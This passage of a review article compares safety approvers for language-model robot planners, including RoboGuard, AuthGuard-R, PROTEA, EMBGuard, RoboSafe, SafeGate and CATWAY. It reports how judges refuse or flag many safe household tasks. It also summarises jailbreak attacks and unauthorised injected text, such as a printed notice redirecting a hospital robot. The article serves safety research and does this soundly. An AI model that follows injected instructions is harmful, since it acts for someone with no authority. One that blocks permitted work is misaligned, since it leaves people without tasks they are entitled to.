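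Kim and colleagues' survey of robot manipulation separates formal guarantees of safety from statistical and empirical evidence. RoboGuard formally guarantees that plans will match the formula, but the evidence that the formula suits the house is only empirical. The guarantee also depends on an accurate world model. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 58 attacks and 61 defences and found that the integrity of the robot's world state was among the less explored topics.

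### RoboGuard's own tests

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on a GPT-4o planner using requests for seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including entering a keep-out zone, spying on someone and driving into a person. They phrased each request in ten ways and ran it in three simulated environments, giving 210 trials for each type of attack. Under the strongest attack prepared without access to RoboGuard, the planner carried out the harmful behaviour in 92.3% of trials on its own and 2.3% with RoboGuard. An attacker who could see both the world model and RoboGuard's internal formulas raised the latter rate to 5.2%. On a physical wheeled robot, the attack succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none with it.

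When someone asked directly for the harmful behaviour, the planner's own training stopped nearly all the requests, and RoboGuard reduced their success rate from 1.3% to 0.2%. The case for RoboGuard therefore rests mainly on its performance against people who set out to misuse the robot. The tests provide much less evidence about how it handles a planner's unintentional mistakes in a kitchen.

Another experiment shows how much the system's safety depends on the model that writes the formulas. In the office-building environments, attacks succeeded in 4.3% of trials with the full system. When the language model had to write its formulas without first reasoning step by step, the rate rose to 12.8%. Increasing the randomness of the model's output raised the rate further, to 25.7%, but made no difference when the model reasoned first. The automaton and the theorem were the same throughout, and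 all the extra failures came from missing or incorrect formulas.

The evidence that RoboGuard doesn't block safe tasks is much weaker. Ravichandran and colleagues report that the robot completed 100% of safe tasks with RoboGuard running, but they tested only ten safe behaviours. An approver that blocked a fifth of all safe tasks would still approve all ten about one time in nine.

The choice of tasks matters more than the number. The indoor tasks include inspecting a plant, counting chairs, finding a lost computer and checking whether a door is closed. None of the tasks requires the robot to approach a person, look at one or hand anything over. Yet in the published examples, RoboGuard barred the robot from inspecting people and from entering any region where it had located a person. With formulas like these, the robot could never deliver a bottle to somebody in a bedroom, because it could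 not enter the room while the person was there. Later retests by other researchers are therefore important for judging how many safe tasks RoboGuard refuses.

This problem is connected to RoboGuard's main strength. The model that writes the formulas doesn't receive the instruction, so it has no basis for writing different formulas for someone who wants to hurt a person and someone who wants to bring them water. Ravichandran and colleagues report that RoboGuard missed some hazards that depended on recognising that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. Without the instruction, the model has to either allow both uses or bar the robot from inspecting the hammer, which also stops it from helping someone hang a picture.

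A designer can change the general rules. For a disaster-response robot, Ravichandran and colleagues replaced the three rules with two: do not obstruct first responders, and avoid hazardous areas. The robot then completed all its safe tasks, including triaging the people in the scene. But the new rules did not cover privacy or harm to people. This solves the problem for a rescue robot, where privacy matters less, but a home robot needs to both approach people and respect their privacy.

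### Safe but unauthorised

A plan can obey all of these rules without having been approved by anyone with the authority to do so. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a hospital robot ordered to take a package of medicine to Nurse Station 101. On the way, its camera picks up a printed notice saying that Station 101 is closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The notice may be genuine, out of date or malicious. The planner changes the destination. The new route involves no collision, excessive speed or hazardous area, so RoboGuard's three rules would give little reason to reject it.

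AuthGuard-R adds a second gate, which checks that the operator has authorized each action. Software turns the operator's request into a structured mission that lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and regions, any numerical limits, and an expiry time. If the request is ambiguous, as in "bring the package to the office", the operator must first say which package and which office. The operator then confirms the mission and signs it digitally. The authorization gate compares each proposed action with the signed mission, and the other gate checks that the action is safe. The robot acts only if both gates accept the action.

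The system also tracks where each piece of information came from. The robot can learn from a camera that a door is closed, but only an authorised person can change the destination. If Station 101 really is closed, the operator can sign a new mission, and until then the robot should stop or ask. This precisely addresses one part of social safety, the danger of obeying someone who has no right to give the order. The system uses the original request, which RoboGuard's rule-writing model never receives, without leaving its interpretation to the planner.

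Chepuri and Srivastava tested the gate with two small planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B. In 240 trials, the planners received text from unauthorised sources that was meant to alter the mission, and they followed it 109 times. Claude followed it in about a fifth of its trials, and Qwen in 60% or 83%, depending on the type of attack. The gate rejected all 109 actions. As with the Safety Chip, the perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because an action counted as unauthorised if it departed from the signed mission, which is what the gate was designed to detect. In a separate test, the gate accepted all seven legitimate actions. No real or simulated robot moved in any of these trials.

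AuthGuard-R's proofs have the same structure as RoboGuard's theorem. They show that every action the gate accepts lies within the signed mission, provided that the gate's software is correct and no one forges a signature or breaks the hash function. The proofs don't show that the operator signed a sensible mission, or that the robot is in the room where its sensors place it.

### Hazards that nobody wrote down

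The usual objection to formal rules is that they catch only what someone thought to write. This happened in an early run of AuthGuard-R. The designers meant the robot to return to base only when a trusted reading showed that its battery was low, but they had left that condition out of the mission. When the planner proposed returning to base, the gate correctly applied the incomplete policy and accepted the proposal.

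RoboGuard is the best available reply to this objection. In one published example, it turned three general rules into formulas about a construction area, a drill and a doorway that the robot must not block, none of which the designer had mentioned. Designers therefore don't have to foresee every hazard. But a person or a model still has to infer the specific rules, and the jump from 4.3% to 12.8% shows how easily a language model can fail to do so. Relying on a model for this also shrinks the part of the system that a proof can cover.

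The available vocabulary also limits which rules can be written. The Safety Chip has statements for where an object is and whether an appliance is on, so somebody could write G ¬(in(fork, microwave) ∧ on(microwave)) to stop the robot from microwaving the metal fork. Covering dishes with metal rims as well would require the world model to record which dishes have them. RoboGuard's formulas, as tested, could not express the fork rule because the robot's commands covered only driving, looking and answering questions. Ravichandran and colleagues add that LTL may be unsuitable where safety depends on the dynamics of the robot's motion, and suggest using a different formal language there.

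Some rules fail because they are too simple for the situation. In one scenario from Kim and colleagues' position paper, a robot is carrying a hot pan to the counter when a child walks towards its path. An approver with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan and leave the robot frozen with the pan in its gripper. Kim and colleagues would prefer the approver to let the robot continue as long as the motion-level safeguard can keep it, say, a metre from the child instead of the usual 30 centimetres. The rules could include that exception, but the next situation would need another. They therefore support a separate approver but doubt that static rules are enough. RoboGuard's developers seem to agree that a single check is not enough. In *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) call for layered guardrails that take account of context.

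As with the written constraints used to train SafeGen-LLM, the objection is stronger for a home than for a warehouse. But an incomplete written rule is easier to repair than a trained planner. After the battery incident, Chepuri and Srivastava added the missing condition and replayed the same action, and the gate rejected it.

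## Using a second model as judge

RoboGuard uses a language model to write its specific rules. Other designs use a second model as a judge to assess directly whether a plan or action is safe.

*EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot told to water the plants by the window, where a power strip lies directly below one of them. Moving the strip would be safe, but watering that plant could send water into it. A rule-based check would catch this only if somebody had foreseen the combination and the world model recorded which objects lie below others. A second model, given the camera image and the words "water the plant", could notice the problem without such a rule. It also accepts guidance in ordinary language, so nobody has to translate it into logic.

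Wang and colleagues make the same argument in general terms: learned approvers handle more varied and less explicit risks than rules do, but need more computing. Learned approvers also come without a proof of correctness, so the case for using one as a judge depends entirely on how often it is right about both safe and dangerous tasks.

### A judge that advises

Khan, Andrev and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics*, describe SAFER, in which a second model advises the planner:

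1. The planner writes a plan from the goal, the robots' abilities and positions, and their observations.
2. A "safety agent", a separate language model, receives the goal, the plan and a list of safety rules. It writes feedback, for example that two robots will occupy the same space or that a step lacks a precondition.
3. The planner revises the plan.
4. During execution, each robot has its own language model that predicts whether the next action is feasible. Failures go back to the planner.
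5. A judge, another language model, checks the plan against 15 risk criteria, such as invalid handovers and working too close to a hazard, and counts the violations.

The safety agent also writes constraints such as "stay away from users", which software converts into limits on the arm's motion. In a demonstration with two physical arms, one arm drew back when a person approached.

Khan and colleagues separate the two roles because a planner's prompt has limited room, and on a long task it can't hold both the history and the safety rules. This argument is probably weaker now that models accept longer prompts. A separate agent may still help by concentrating on hazards, but in SAFER it can't veto a plan. The judge scores plans without blocking them, so a plan with many violations can still run. SAFER is therefore closer to a better planner than to a system for approving plans.

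The test used 40 tasks from COHERENT, a benchmark in which robot arms, a quadrotor and a robot dog work together. SAFER cut violations by 47%, to about 18 per task, with GPT-4o as the model, and by 77.5%, to about 8, with DeepSeek-r1. Both reductions are relative to GPT-4o without SAFER, so the 77.5% overstates the safety agent's effect by including the benefit of switching to a stronger model.

The counts are hard to interpret. With eighteen violations in a plan of about 15 steps, either the plans were still very unsafe or the judge counted trivial faults. Khan and colleagues report no comparison with human judgement that would settle which explanation is right. They had no separate set of safe tasks and reported neither refusals nor completed tasks, so the results give little evidence of whether the safety agent's advice interfered with the tasks.

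### Judging a plan one action at a time

A judge with a veto has to find the hazard in the plan. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why this is hard when the plan is long. A house contains many objects, but only a few of the relations between them matter. Steps that are dangerous in combination may also be separated by many ordinary steps.

Their system, PROTEA, handles these problems separately:

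1. It removes from the world model all the objects that the plan doesn't involve.
2. The judge receives the next action, the remaining objects and their states, the earlier actions and a list of valid commands. It answers "malicious" or "not malicious".
3. If the action passes, a second call to a language model predicts how the action will change the scene, and PROTEA stores the new state in an external memory.
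4. The process repeats until the judge flags an action or the plan ends.

The project page for *PROTEA* includes a 23-step plan for making toast, with a fire hazard hidden in it. Fifteen steps separate the moment when the robot puts paper in a frying pan from the moment when it switches on the stove. A shortened version shows what the memory contributes:

| Next action | Relevant state in memory | Correct verdict |
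|---|---|---|
| Put the paper in the frying pan | The pan is empty and off the stove | Allow |
| Put the bread in the toaster and switch it on | The pan holds paper | Allow |
| Put the frying pan on the stove | The pan holds paper; the stove is off | Allow |
| Switch on the stove | The pan on the stove holds paper | Block |

Paper in a cold pan is harmless, and robots that cook have to put pans on stoves and turn the stoves on. A judge that received only the last action would have no reason to block it. A judge that received the whole plan would have all the facts, but would need to connect the first step with the last despite the toast-making steps in between. PROTEA gives the judge the record of the paper together with the stove action. This works only if the memory is correct, and the memory holds a model's predictions, not observations. If the update after the first step failed to record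 the paper, the last step would look like ordinary cooking.

Altaweel and colleagues tested PROTEA on HarmPlan, a dataset of 1,438 household plans. They inserted harmful behaviours into 750 ordinary plans from the VirtualHome simulator, with at least five harmless steps between the harmful ones in the hardest cases. The test had no live planner, so it measured detection but not how many tasks a robot would complete.

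The evaluation compared PROTEA with two simpler judges. Both receive the whole plan at once, one with the full world model and the other with irrelevant objects removed. In the table, precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged, so the missed-hazard rate is 100% minus recall.

| Model used as judge | Whole plan, full world model: precision / recall | PROTEA: precision / recall |
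|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% / 94.0% | 80.7% / 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% / 85.5% | 75.4% / 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% / 95.5% | 68.9% / 94.6% |

For these three models, judging plans step by step caught no more harmful plans and produced many more false alarms. If the 750 original plans are the harmless ones in the dataset, Grok-3-mini's false-positive rate rose from about 7% to about 39%. The judges flagged a robot for approaching a bin, for throwing away clean towels, and for switching a light on after switching another off. Altaweel and colleagues attribute this to overcautious reasoning. The design probably contributes too, because PROTEA's judge receives the past actions but not the future ones. It must predict what the robot will do at the bin, while a judge with the whole plan is given that information.

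The other three models had more room to improve. When given the whole plan, Llama 3.3 70B flagged only 79% of harmful plans, Mixtral 8x22B 53% and Phi-4 51%, and all three did worse as the harmful steps moved further apart. Removing irrelevant objects improved recall by up to about 30% on the harder plans, and PROTEA improved it further. PROTEA helped most with plans that disposed of keys, wallets or phones, the hardest category for all the judges.

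Altaweel and colleagues suggest either PROTEA or the simpler method for models that reason step by step before answering. The simpler method looks better in their own results, because it matched PROTEA's recall with one model call, while PROTEA needs two for almost every action. PROTEA might be the better choice for much longer plans.

Both methods give a single verdict on the whole plan, which suits partly legitimate instructions poorly. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) tested a single-plan judge on instructions that mixed safe and unsafe requests. The judge let some attacks through, and task success for the judge and two other approvers, including RoboGuard, fell to between 16% and 20%. All three had scored above 80% on instructions with no legitimate content, where refusing everything was the right answer.

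### Training a judge to name the hazard

PROTEA uses general-purpose models without further training. Choi and colleagues instead trained a small model, EMBGuard, solely to act as the judge. It receives a camera image and a proposed action, and returns whether the action is risky, which of seven kinds of physical risk applies, and a description of the hazard. The seven kinds are fire, electricity, falls, cuts, crushing, contamination and chemical exposure, so EMBGuard does not cover social harm.

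Choi and colleagues designed the training data to teach the model that risk depends on both the action and the scene. They wrote example hazards based on injury classifications and accident records, then used GPT-5.1 to expand these to 2,400 scenarios, each with several variants. In the power-strip scenario, watering the plant is risky, but moving the strip is safe even though the hazard is still in view, and watering is safe once the strip is gone. Another variant adds a second hazard, so the model has to identify which one the action would trigger. An image generator produced the pictures, and a second model filtered out those that lacked the intended hazard. This left 15,100 image-action pairs, 7,800 risky and 7,300 safe. They used these pairs to train two versions of Qwen-3-VL, with 2 billion and 4 billion parameters, which take about 0.5 and 0.7 seconds per check, respectively.

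For a test closer to real use, they took 329 photographs in homes and laboratories. The first two columns below show how often the judge correctly identified whether the action was risky. The last column shows the share of correctly detected risks for which it also named the right hazard.

| Judge | Risky or safe, generated images | Risky or safe, photographs | Hazard named, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
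| Qwen-3-VL-4B, untrained | 58.3% | 47.3% | 10.5% |
| EMBGuard-4B | 71.2% | 54.3% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 69.1% | 55.8% | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.4% | 58.4% | 29.3% |

Training helped, and a model small enough to run on one graphics card came close to much larger ones at telling risky actions from safe ones. But all these scores on photographs are poor. On a balanced sample of the photographs, human annotators got 85.6% right and EMBGuard-4B got 50.5%, about what guessing would get. Much of what it learned from generated images evidently did not carry over to real rooms.

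The untrained models erred mainly towards caution. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 83.3% of the safe cases. The untrained models also favoured dangers obvious in a picture, such as fire and sharp edges, over contamination, crushing and chemicals. When the real risk was one of these less visible kinds, the proprietary models placed it in the right group 35.5% of the time and EMBGuard 63.0%. EMBGuard did worse on the obvious kinds, at 73.4% against 93.9% for the proprietary models.

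Choi and colleagues also tested the judges on plans from IS-Bench, the household benchmark that Lee and colleagues used for SafeBranch. The judges again assessed each step of prepared plans, with no live planner. Each plan dealt with the hazard before the risky action.

EMBGuard-4B caught 71.7% of the risky steps, but only 25.7% of its alarms were correct. Together with its overall accuracy, these figures imply that it flagged nearly two in five safe steps. The same calculation gives nearly three in five for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about three in ten for GPT-5.1. EMBGuard therefore improves on the most cautious general model, but not on general models as a group. At EMBGuard's rate, a robot would probably be interrupted several times during a ten-step errand.

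The judge should name the hazard because the planner has to fix it. When Choi and colleagues gave planners the right kind of risk and the right hazard, the next action matched a human-written remedy 90.4% of the time. It matched 58.6% of the time when only the hazard was wrong, and 28.4% when both were wrong. In one case, the proposed action was to turn on a stove with an oil bottle on it, but the judge warned about an overhanging pan handle. The planner then chose to adjust the handle, which did nothing about the oil. These results are good evidence for having the judge name the hazard, but they also make EMBGuard's score of 14.6% for naming hazards in photographs its most worrying result.

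Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a judge can't assess what the camera misses, such as a lit stove outside the frame. They did not test EMBGuard on a physical robot.

### A judge that writes its own checks

*RoboSafe* (2025) combines a judge with the executable rules of the previous section. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identifies what could go wrong and writes a short Python test for it, which an ordinary interpreter runs. Unlike RoboGuard's rule-writing model, this model receives the instruction along with the camera image and writes new tests for each action.

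The forward check looks for danger in the next action:

1. The model lists the visible objects with their states and relevant properties, such as whether they are sharp.
2. Software retrieves the three most similar cases from a memory of earlier situations, each with its reasoning and its test.
3. Using these as examples, the model reasons about the proposed action and writes tests for it, for instance that the robot must not be holding a knife, fork or hammer.
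4. The interpreter runs the tests, and if any of them detects a risk, RoboSafe blocks the action.

The backward check looks for danger in the order of actions. At the start of the task, the model infers from the instruction which actions depend on each other. It can require one action before another (take the fork out before starting the microwave), within a set number of steps after another (turn the stove off within two steps of lighting it), or immediately after another. RoboSafe compares these requirements with the robot's recent actions. If the robot is about to break a requirement, RoboSafe inserts the missing action, such as turning off the stove, and then resumes the original plan.

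The tests used SafeAgentBench, with GPT-4o as the planner in three common planning set-ups. They included 300 explicitly dangerous tasks, 50 longer tasks in which the danger depended on timing, and 300 safe tasks. The averages below compare RoboSafe with AgentSpec, which applies hand-written rules, and ThinkSafe, which asks a model whether each action is harmful.

| Approver | Dangerous tasks carried out | Long tasks planned safely | Safe tasks completed |
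|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 10.0% | 96.2% |
| AgentSpec | 66.2% | 9.3% | 91.2% |
| ThinkSafe | 7.6% | 6.0% | 24.1% |
| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 36.7% | 89.0% |

AgentSpec's rules rarely interfered with safe tasks but missed most of the danger. ThinkSafe prevented nearly as much harm as RoboSafe, but it also stopped about three-quarters of the safe tasks. This comparison is the strongest evidence for a carefully designed judge, because it used a large set of safe tasks and a planner that actually tried to complete them.

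RoboSafe had some advantage on this benchmark because its memory started with eight cases based on SafeAgentBench's own training tasks, and it added new ones as it ran. The examples can't fully explain its results, since GuardAgent, a general-purpose guardrail with eight examples from the same benchmark, correctly refused only 33% of the dangerous tasks, against RoboSafe's 90%. But the hazards in a new house would be less familiar, and even on this benchmark, nearly two-thirds of the long tasks still had no safe plan. The physical test covered only two dangerous tasks on a small arm, and no safe ones. RoboSafe stopped the arm both times, once after the arm had picked up a knife. Wang and colleagues have since retested EMBGuard and RoboSafe on one fixed planner, and no approver did best on every measure.

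### Does a judge need special training?

RoboSafe did well with an untrained model that was given examples and a way to run its tests. But in *Think Twice, Act Once*, Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026) found no benefit from using an untrained model to check a robot's actions. Their system, VEGAS, is meant to make robots more competent, not safer. At each step, the planner proposes 16 candidate actions. A verifier assesses each candidate five times, reasoning before it answers whether the action is correct, and the robot performs the action with the best average.

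Singhi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on successful household runs and used it as the planner. For the verifier, they used the same base model, first without further training and then after training it on correct and incorrect actions. To get incorrect actions, they had OpenAI's o3 rewrite successful runs to include realistic mistakes, such as fetching the wrong object or picking something up before finding it. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on two household benchmarks.

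| Set-up | LangR | EB-ALFRED |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 65% | 44% |
| With untrained verifier | 64% | 44% |
| With trained verifier | 71% | 49% |

A second model family, Gemma, showed the same pattern on EB-ALFRED, scoring 48% alone, 48% with an untrained verifier and 51% with a trained one. The trained Qwen verifier also raised the score of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a planner more than twenty times its size, from 30% to 38%.

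This may carry over to safety, in which case adding an off-the-shelf model as approver would achieve little. A safety judge has the same difficulty assessing an action from a partial view of the room, and in SafeBranch's experiments self-verification barely reduced unsafe behaviour. In EMBGuard's tests, training a small model on examples of both right and wrong actions improved its safety judgements, much as it improved the verifier in VEGAS.

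But the experiment differs from a safety check in important ways. The untrained verifier was a very small model judging a planner that had been trained on the task, so it was probably worse at the task than the planner. It may also have missed the same problems the planner did. Singhi and colleagues did not test a large untrained model as the verifier, though most designers would use a large model. In the SafeBranch experiments, an untrained GPT-4o critic greatly increased safe completion.

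The verifier also could only rank the candidates, not reject them all, so if all 16 were wrong, the robot still performed one of them. Singhi and colleagues measured task success, which can stay the same even when harm falls. For example, an approver that stops a robot from heating a metal fork prevents harm even if the robot never finishes making lunch.

Danger may also be easier for a general model to recognise than progress. Judging whether "find an armchair" is the right next step requires knowing which piece of furniture this simulator counts as the "large comfortable lounging spot", while it is common knowledge that metal doesn't belong in a microwave. GPT-4o-mini caught 94% of HarmPlan's harmful plans without special training, although many of them were blatant, such as putting a cat on a stove.

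So the VEGAS result is a good reason not to use a second copy of a small planner as the approver, but it is weak evidence against large untrained judges. The tests of ThinkSafe and Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest that these larger judges catch most of the danger but also stop a great many safe actions, a problem that training or examples would have to correct.

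## Asking a person before acting

Some of the safe actions that a judge stops are ones it lacked the information to judge correctly. In the errand with the unmarked bottle, for example, the judge can't tell whether the action is safe until someone says what the bottle contains. If it can only approve or reject the plan, it has to guess.

If one unmarked bottle in twenty holds something harmful, an approver that allows every errand involving an unmarked bottle will do harm once in twenty errands, while one that blocks them all will refuse nineteen harmless errands for each harmful one. An approver that asks a person first must ask twenty questions to catch one harmful errand, but it avoids both outcomes if the person knows the answer and gives it honestly.

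Deciding when to ask is the hard part. A robot acts on guesses if it asks too rarely, but its users may learn to approve everything without reading if it asks too often. A question can also have moral side effects, since asking which knife to use on someone implies that the robot is willing to use one. Researchers have tried several rules for when a robot should ask, and these detect different kinds of uncertainty.

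### Asking which action the person means

In KnowNo, the system that Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced, the robot asks when it can't narrow its next step down to one option. One of their examples is the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. It works as follows:

1. The planner writes four candidate next steps, and software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
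2. The planner answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score.
3. Software keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning unreliable scores into sets with a known error rate. The researchers collect N example scenarios and label the right option in each. For each scenario they compute 1 minus the score of the right option, then sort these values from smallest to largest. If ε is the failure rate they are willing to accept, they take the value at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, and call it q̂. The threshold is 1 − q̂.

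With 400 scenarios and an accepted failure rate of 15%, the position is 341. If the value there is 0.7, the threshold is 0.3. If the plastic bowl scores 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.35, both exceed the threshold, so both options stay in the set and the robot asks a person.

The method guarantees that the set will contain the right option in at least 85% of new scenarios, on average, if they come from the same source as the examples. This holds even if the planner's scores are poor, because poor scores lead to larger sets and more questions. In an office kitchen, a physical robot using KnowNo picked a correct plan in 87% of scenarios and asked for help in 67%. Without help, it picked a correct plan in 62%. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, a weaker planner for this purpose, KnowNo still succeeded in 87% of scenarios but asked for help in 86%. It asked for help often in both cases,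 though the researchers had deliberately made the scenarios ambiguous.

KnowNo's guarantee covers whether the robot does what the person means. It assumes that the person answers faithfully, so if they pick the metal bowl, the robot puts it in the microwave. KnowNo has no separate way to refuse.

Asking a person for clarification doesn't help if the robot can't do the task whatever the answer. *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) therefore separates ambiguous commands from infeasible ones. The system samples 15 plans for the same command, varying the examples in the prompt and the order of the objects, and measures how much the plans differ. If they differ by more than a threshold, the system gives the model a description of the robot and its skills and prompts it to output whether the robot could do the task. The system classes the command as infeasible if the output is "no" and as ambiguous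 if it is "yes". For an ambiguous command, the model writes a question, the system adds the person's reply to the prompt, and the process starts again.

Whether a command is clear, ambiguous or infeasible depends on the robot as well as the words. "He looks tired, can you help him?" is clear to a cooking robot with a coffee machine, infeasible for a cleaning robot, and ambiguous for a massage robot. On about 5,200 commands of this kind, the best version of CLARA chose the right category 71% of the time, compared with 53% when the same model picked a category directly. In one mistake, it accepted "Cook something delicious for me" as clear and planned to fetch the bacon. It also tends to ask about objects that the robot merely hasn't found yet. Because Park and colleagues set the uncertainty threshold at the 80th percentile of clear commands, roughly one clear command in five will be classed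 as uncertain.

Neither system would help much with the bottle. If there is only one bottle in the fridge, there is one sensible way to begin, and all 15 sampled plans would probably agree on it, but their agreement would not establish that the result is safe. CLARA has no category for danger. In its physical tests, commands to smash an object counted as infeasible because the robot could only hand things over, and that reason would not apply to a robot with a hammer.

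### SafeGate: asking for a missing fact

SafeGate looks for danger directly. It receives the command, a description of the scene, a profile of the person whom the robot serves, and a statement of what the robot can do. A language model then analyses the hazards at three levels:

- At the task level, it considers only the words of the command and the dangers that come with this kind of action and object anywhere.
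- At the scene level, it adds the layout, the objects and the other people present.
- At the user level, it adds the profile. Its instructions are to list relevant facts that are missing, and not to assume that they are harmless.

At each level, the model considers four kinds of hazard, which Obi and colleagues adapted from international safety standards for machinery and personal care robots. Physical hazards injure people or damage things, and psychological ones include fear and loss of privacy. Operational hazards arise when a task exceeds the robot's abilities. Consequential hazards appear after an action that went smoothly, such as leaving a box where somebody will trip over it. The model rates each hazard's severity, notes whether anything could prevent it, and flags identifications it is unsure of. It also marks each missing fact as critical or not.

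The next stage matches each hazard to a template from a library written by people. Each template lists conditions that would prevent that class of hazard. Some conditions must hold throughout the task, some must hold before a particular action, and some halt the robot at once. The system fills in the template with objects from the command, so a general template about harmful substances becomes one about this bottle.

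Ordinary software then goes through a fixed list of rules and applies the first one that fits:

1. Reject the command if it involves a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, such as throwing a knife at a person.
2. Ask if there is a severe hazard and the model doesn't know whether anything can prevent it.
3. Defer if any hazard has no template. A reply can't resolve this, because someone has to add a template to the library.
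4. Ask if a critical fact is missing.
5. Ask if a hazard of the highest severity is present but the model is unsure that it identified it correctly.
6. Otherwise, authorise the command.

For an authorised command, the conditions from the matched templates form a "task safety contract". The planner receives this contract as constraints, software checks the finished plan against it, and a monitor enforces it while the robot moves. If the plan still violates the contract after a fixed number of repairs, SafeGate withdraws the authorisation.

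Obi and colleagues themselves use the bottle errand as a case that SafeGate refers to a human. They don't print the full analysis, but it might go like this:

| Level | Hazard | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The bottle may hold something harmful to drink | The contents (critical) |
| Scene | The robot may intrude on someone in a private room | Whether the person expects the robot |
| User | The drink may be wrong for this person | Age, medical restrictions and whether the person is awake (critical) |

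Suppose the model rates the first and third hazards as severe but preventable, because somebody can check the bottle first, and the library has templates for all three hazards. Rule 4 is then the first that applies, so the robot asks what is in the bottle and who it is for. If the reply is "water, for my husband, who's awake", the analysis runs again with these facts and rule 6 authorises the errand, perhaps on the condition that the robot knock before entering. If the reply is "drain cleaner, for the baby", rule 1 should reject the errand.

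Rule 3 comes before rule 4, so if the library had no template for intruding on someone in a bedroom, rule 3 would end the errand before rule 4 could produce a question. The user would have to write a hazard template to get a bottle of water delivered, even if the husband had asked for the robot to come in. Putting rule 4 first would prevent some of these failures without weakening the gate, because rule 3 would still apply after the reply if the hazard remained.

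As with RoboGuard's formulas, the result depends on what a language model writes. If the model fails to list a fact as critical, rule 4 can't fire.

### SafeGate's results

Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages on a benchmark of 230 commands for manipulation, navigation and assistance. SafeGate used GPT-4o for its hazard analysis. For comparison, they gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash the same information in a single prompt and asked each model to authorise, defer or reject the command.

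| System | Safe tasks authorised | Unsafe tasks authorised | Safe tasks deferred | Ambiguous tasks deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o, prompted directly | 51.8% | 0% | 48.2% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted directly | 12.0% | 0% | 79.5% | 71.7% |

The first two columns support the structured analysis. With the same underlying model, SafeGate authorised far more of the safe tasks and still let none of the 100 unsafe ones through. But GPT-4o didn't refuse any safe tasks, as the third column shows. It deferred all 40 that it failed to authorise, while SafeGate deferred four and rejected two. If somebody had answered GPT-4o's questions, the robot might eventually have done every safe task. GPT-4o asked too many questions, which is irritating but easier to tolerate than refusing half the tasks would be.

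The last column shows SafeGate's main weakness. Asking was the right response to the ambiguous tasks, but the percentages imply that SafeGate deferred only 13 of 46, while GPT-4o deferred 42. Obi and colleagues suggest that SafeGate could resolve some of the other 33 by reasoning. Their figures don't show how many of these it authorised and how many it rejected. Any it authorised went ahead without a fact that the benchmark's labellers considered necessary, and such cases don't count towards the 0% in the second column. SafeGate therefore seems good at not interrupting people during routine tasks, but not yet at asking them when a task is ambiguous.

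SafeGate did better in a smaller test in the AI2-THOR household simulator, where it stopped all 30 hazardous tasks, including ten that lacked essential information. The set contained no safe tasks, so a gate that blocked everything would have done as well. The ability to defer still gives SafeGate an advantage over RoboGuard, a plan checker that cannot defer. RoboGuard authorised 15 of the 21 benchmark commands that SafeGate deferred.

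### CATWAY: putting a price on each mistake

SafeGate's rules don't account for the cost of asking a question. Whether the robot asks depends on whether the model labels a fact "critical", and an operator who wanted fewer questions would have to change the prompts or the rules. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) instead uses explicit costs to decide whether to ask.

CATWAY sorts instructions into four conditions. A clear instruction is feasible and permitted and has one reasonable reading. An ambiguous one has several readings that lead to different actions. An infeasible one needs something that the robot lacks, and an unsafe one breaks a safety rule or comes from somebody with no authority to give it. The operator assigns a loss to each combination of condition and response. Derner's main tests used these values:

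| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The values express preferences, and Derner did not measure them. Under these values, executing an unsafe instruction is the worst mistake, and refusing a clear instruction is four times as bad as asking about it needlessly.

Let c, a, i and u be the probabilities that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. The expected loss of each response is the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by the matching probability:

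- Execute: 5a + 3i + 20u
- Ask: c + i + 2u
- Refuse: 4c + 3a

The gate chooses the response with the smallest expected loss. Executing beats asking when 5a + 3i + 20u < c + i + 2u, which simplifies to:

c > 5a + 2i + 18u

Refusing beats asking when 4c + 3a < c + i + 2u, or 3(c + a) < i + 2u. The four probabilities add up to 1, so c + a equals 1 − i − u. Substituting this gives:

4i + 5u > 3

If neither inequality holds, the robot asks a person. The second example below is the same as the first, except that two percentage points move from "clear" to "unsafe".

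| c, a, i, u | Loss if it executes | Loss if it asks | Loss if it refuses | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 3.72 | Execute |
| 0.88, 0.04, 0.03, 0.05 | 1.29 | 1.01 | 3.64 | Ask |

The first inequality gives the same result. In the first case, the right-hand side is 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.54 = 0.80, which is less than 0.90. In the second, it is 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.90 = 1.16, which is more than 0.88.

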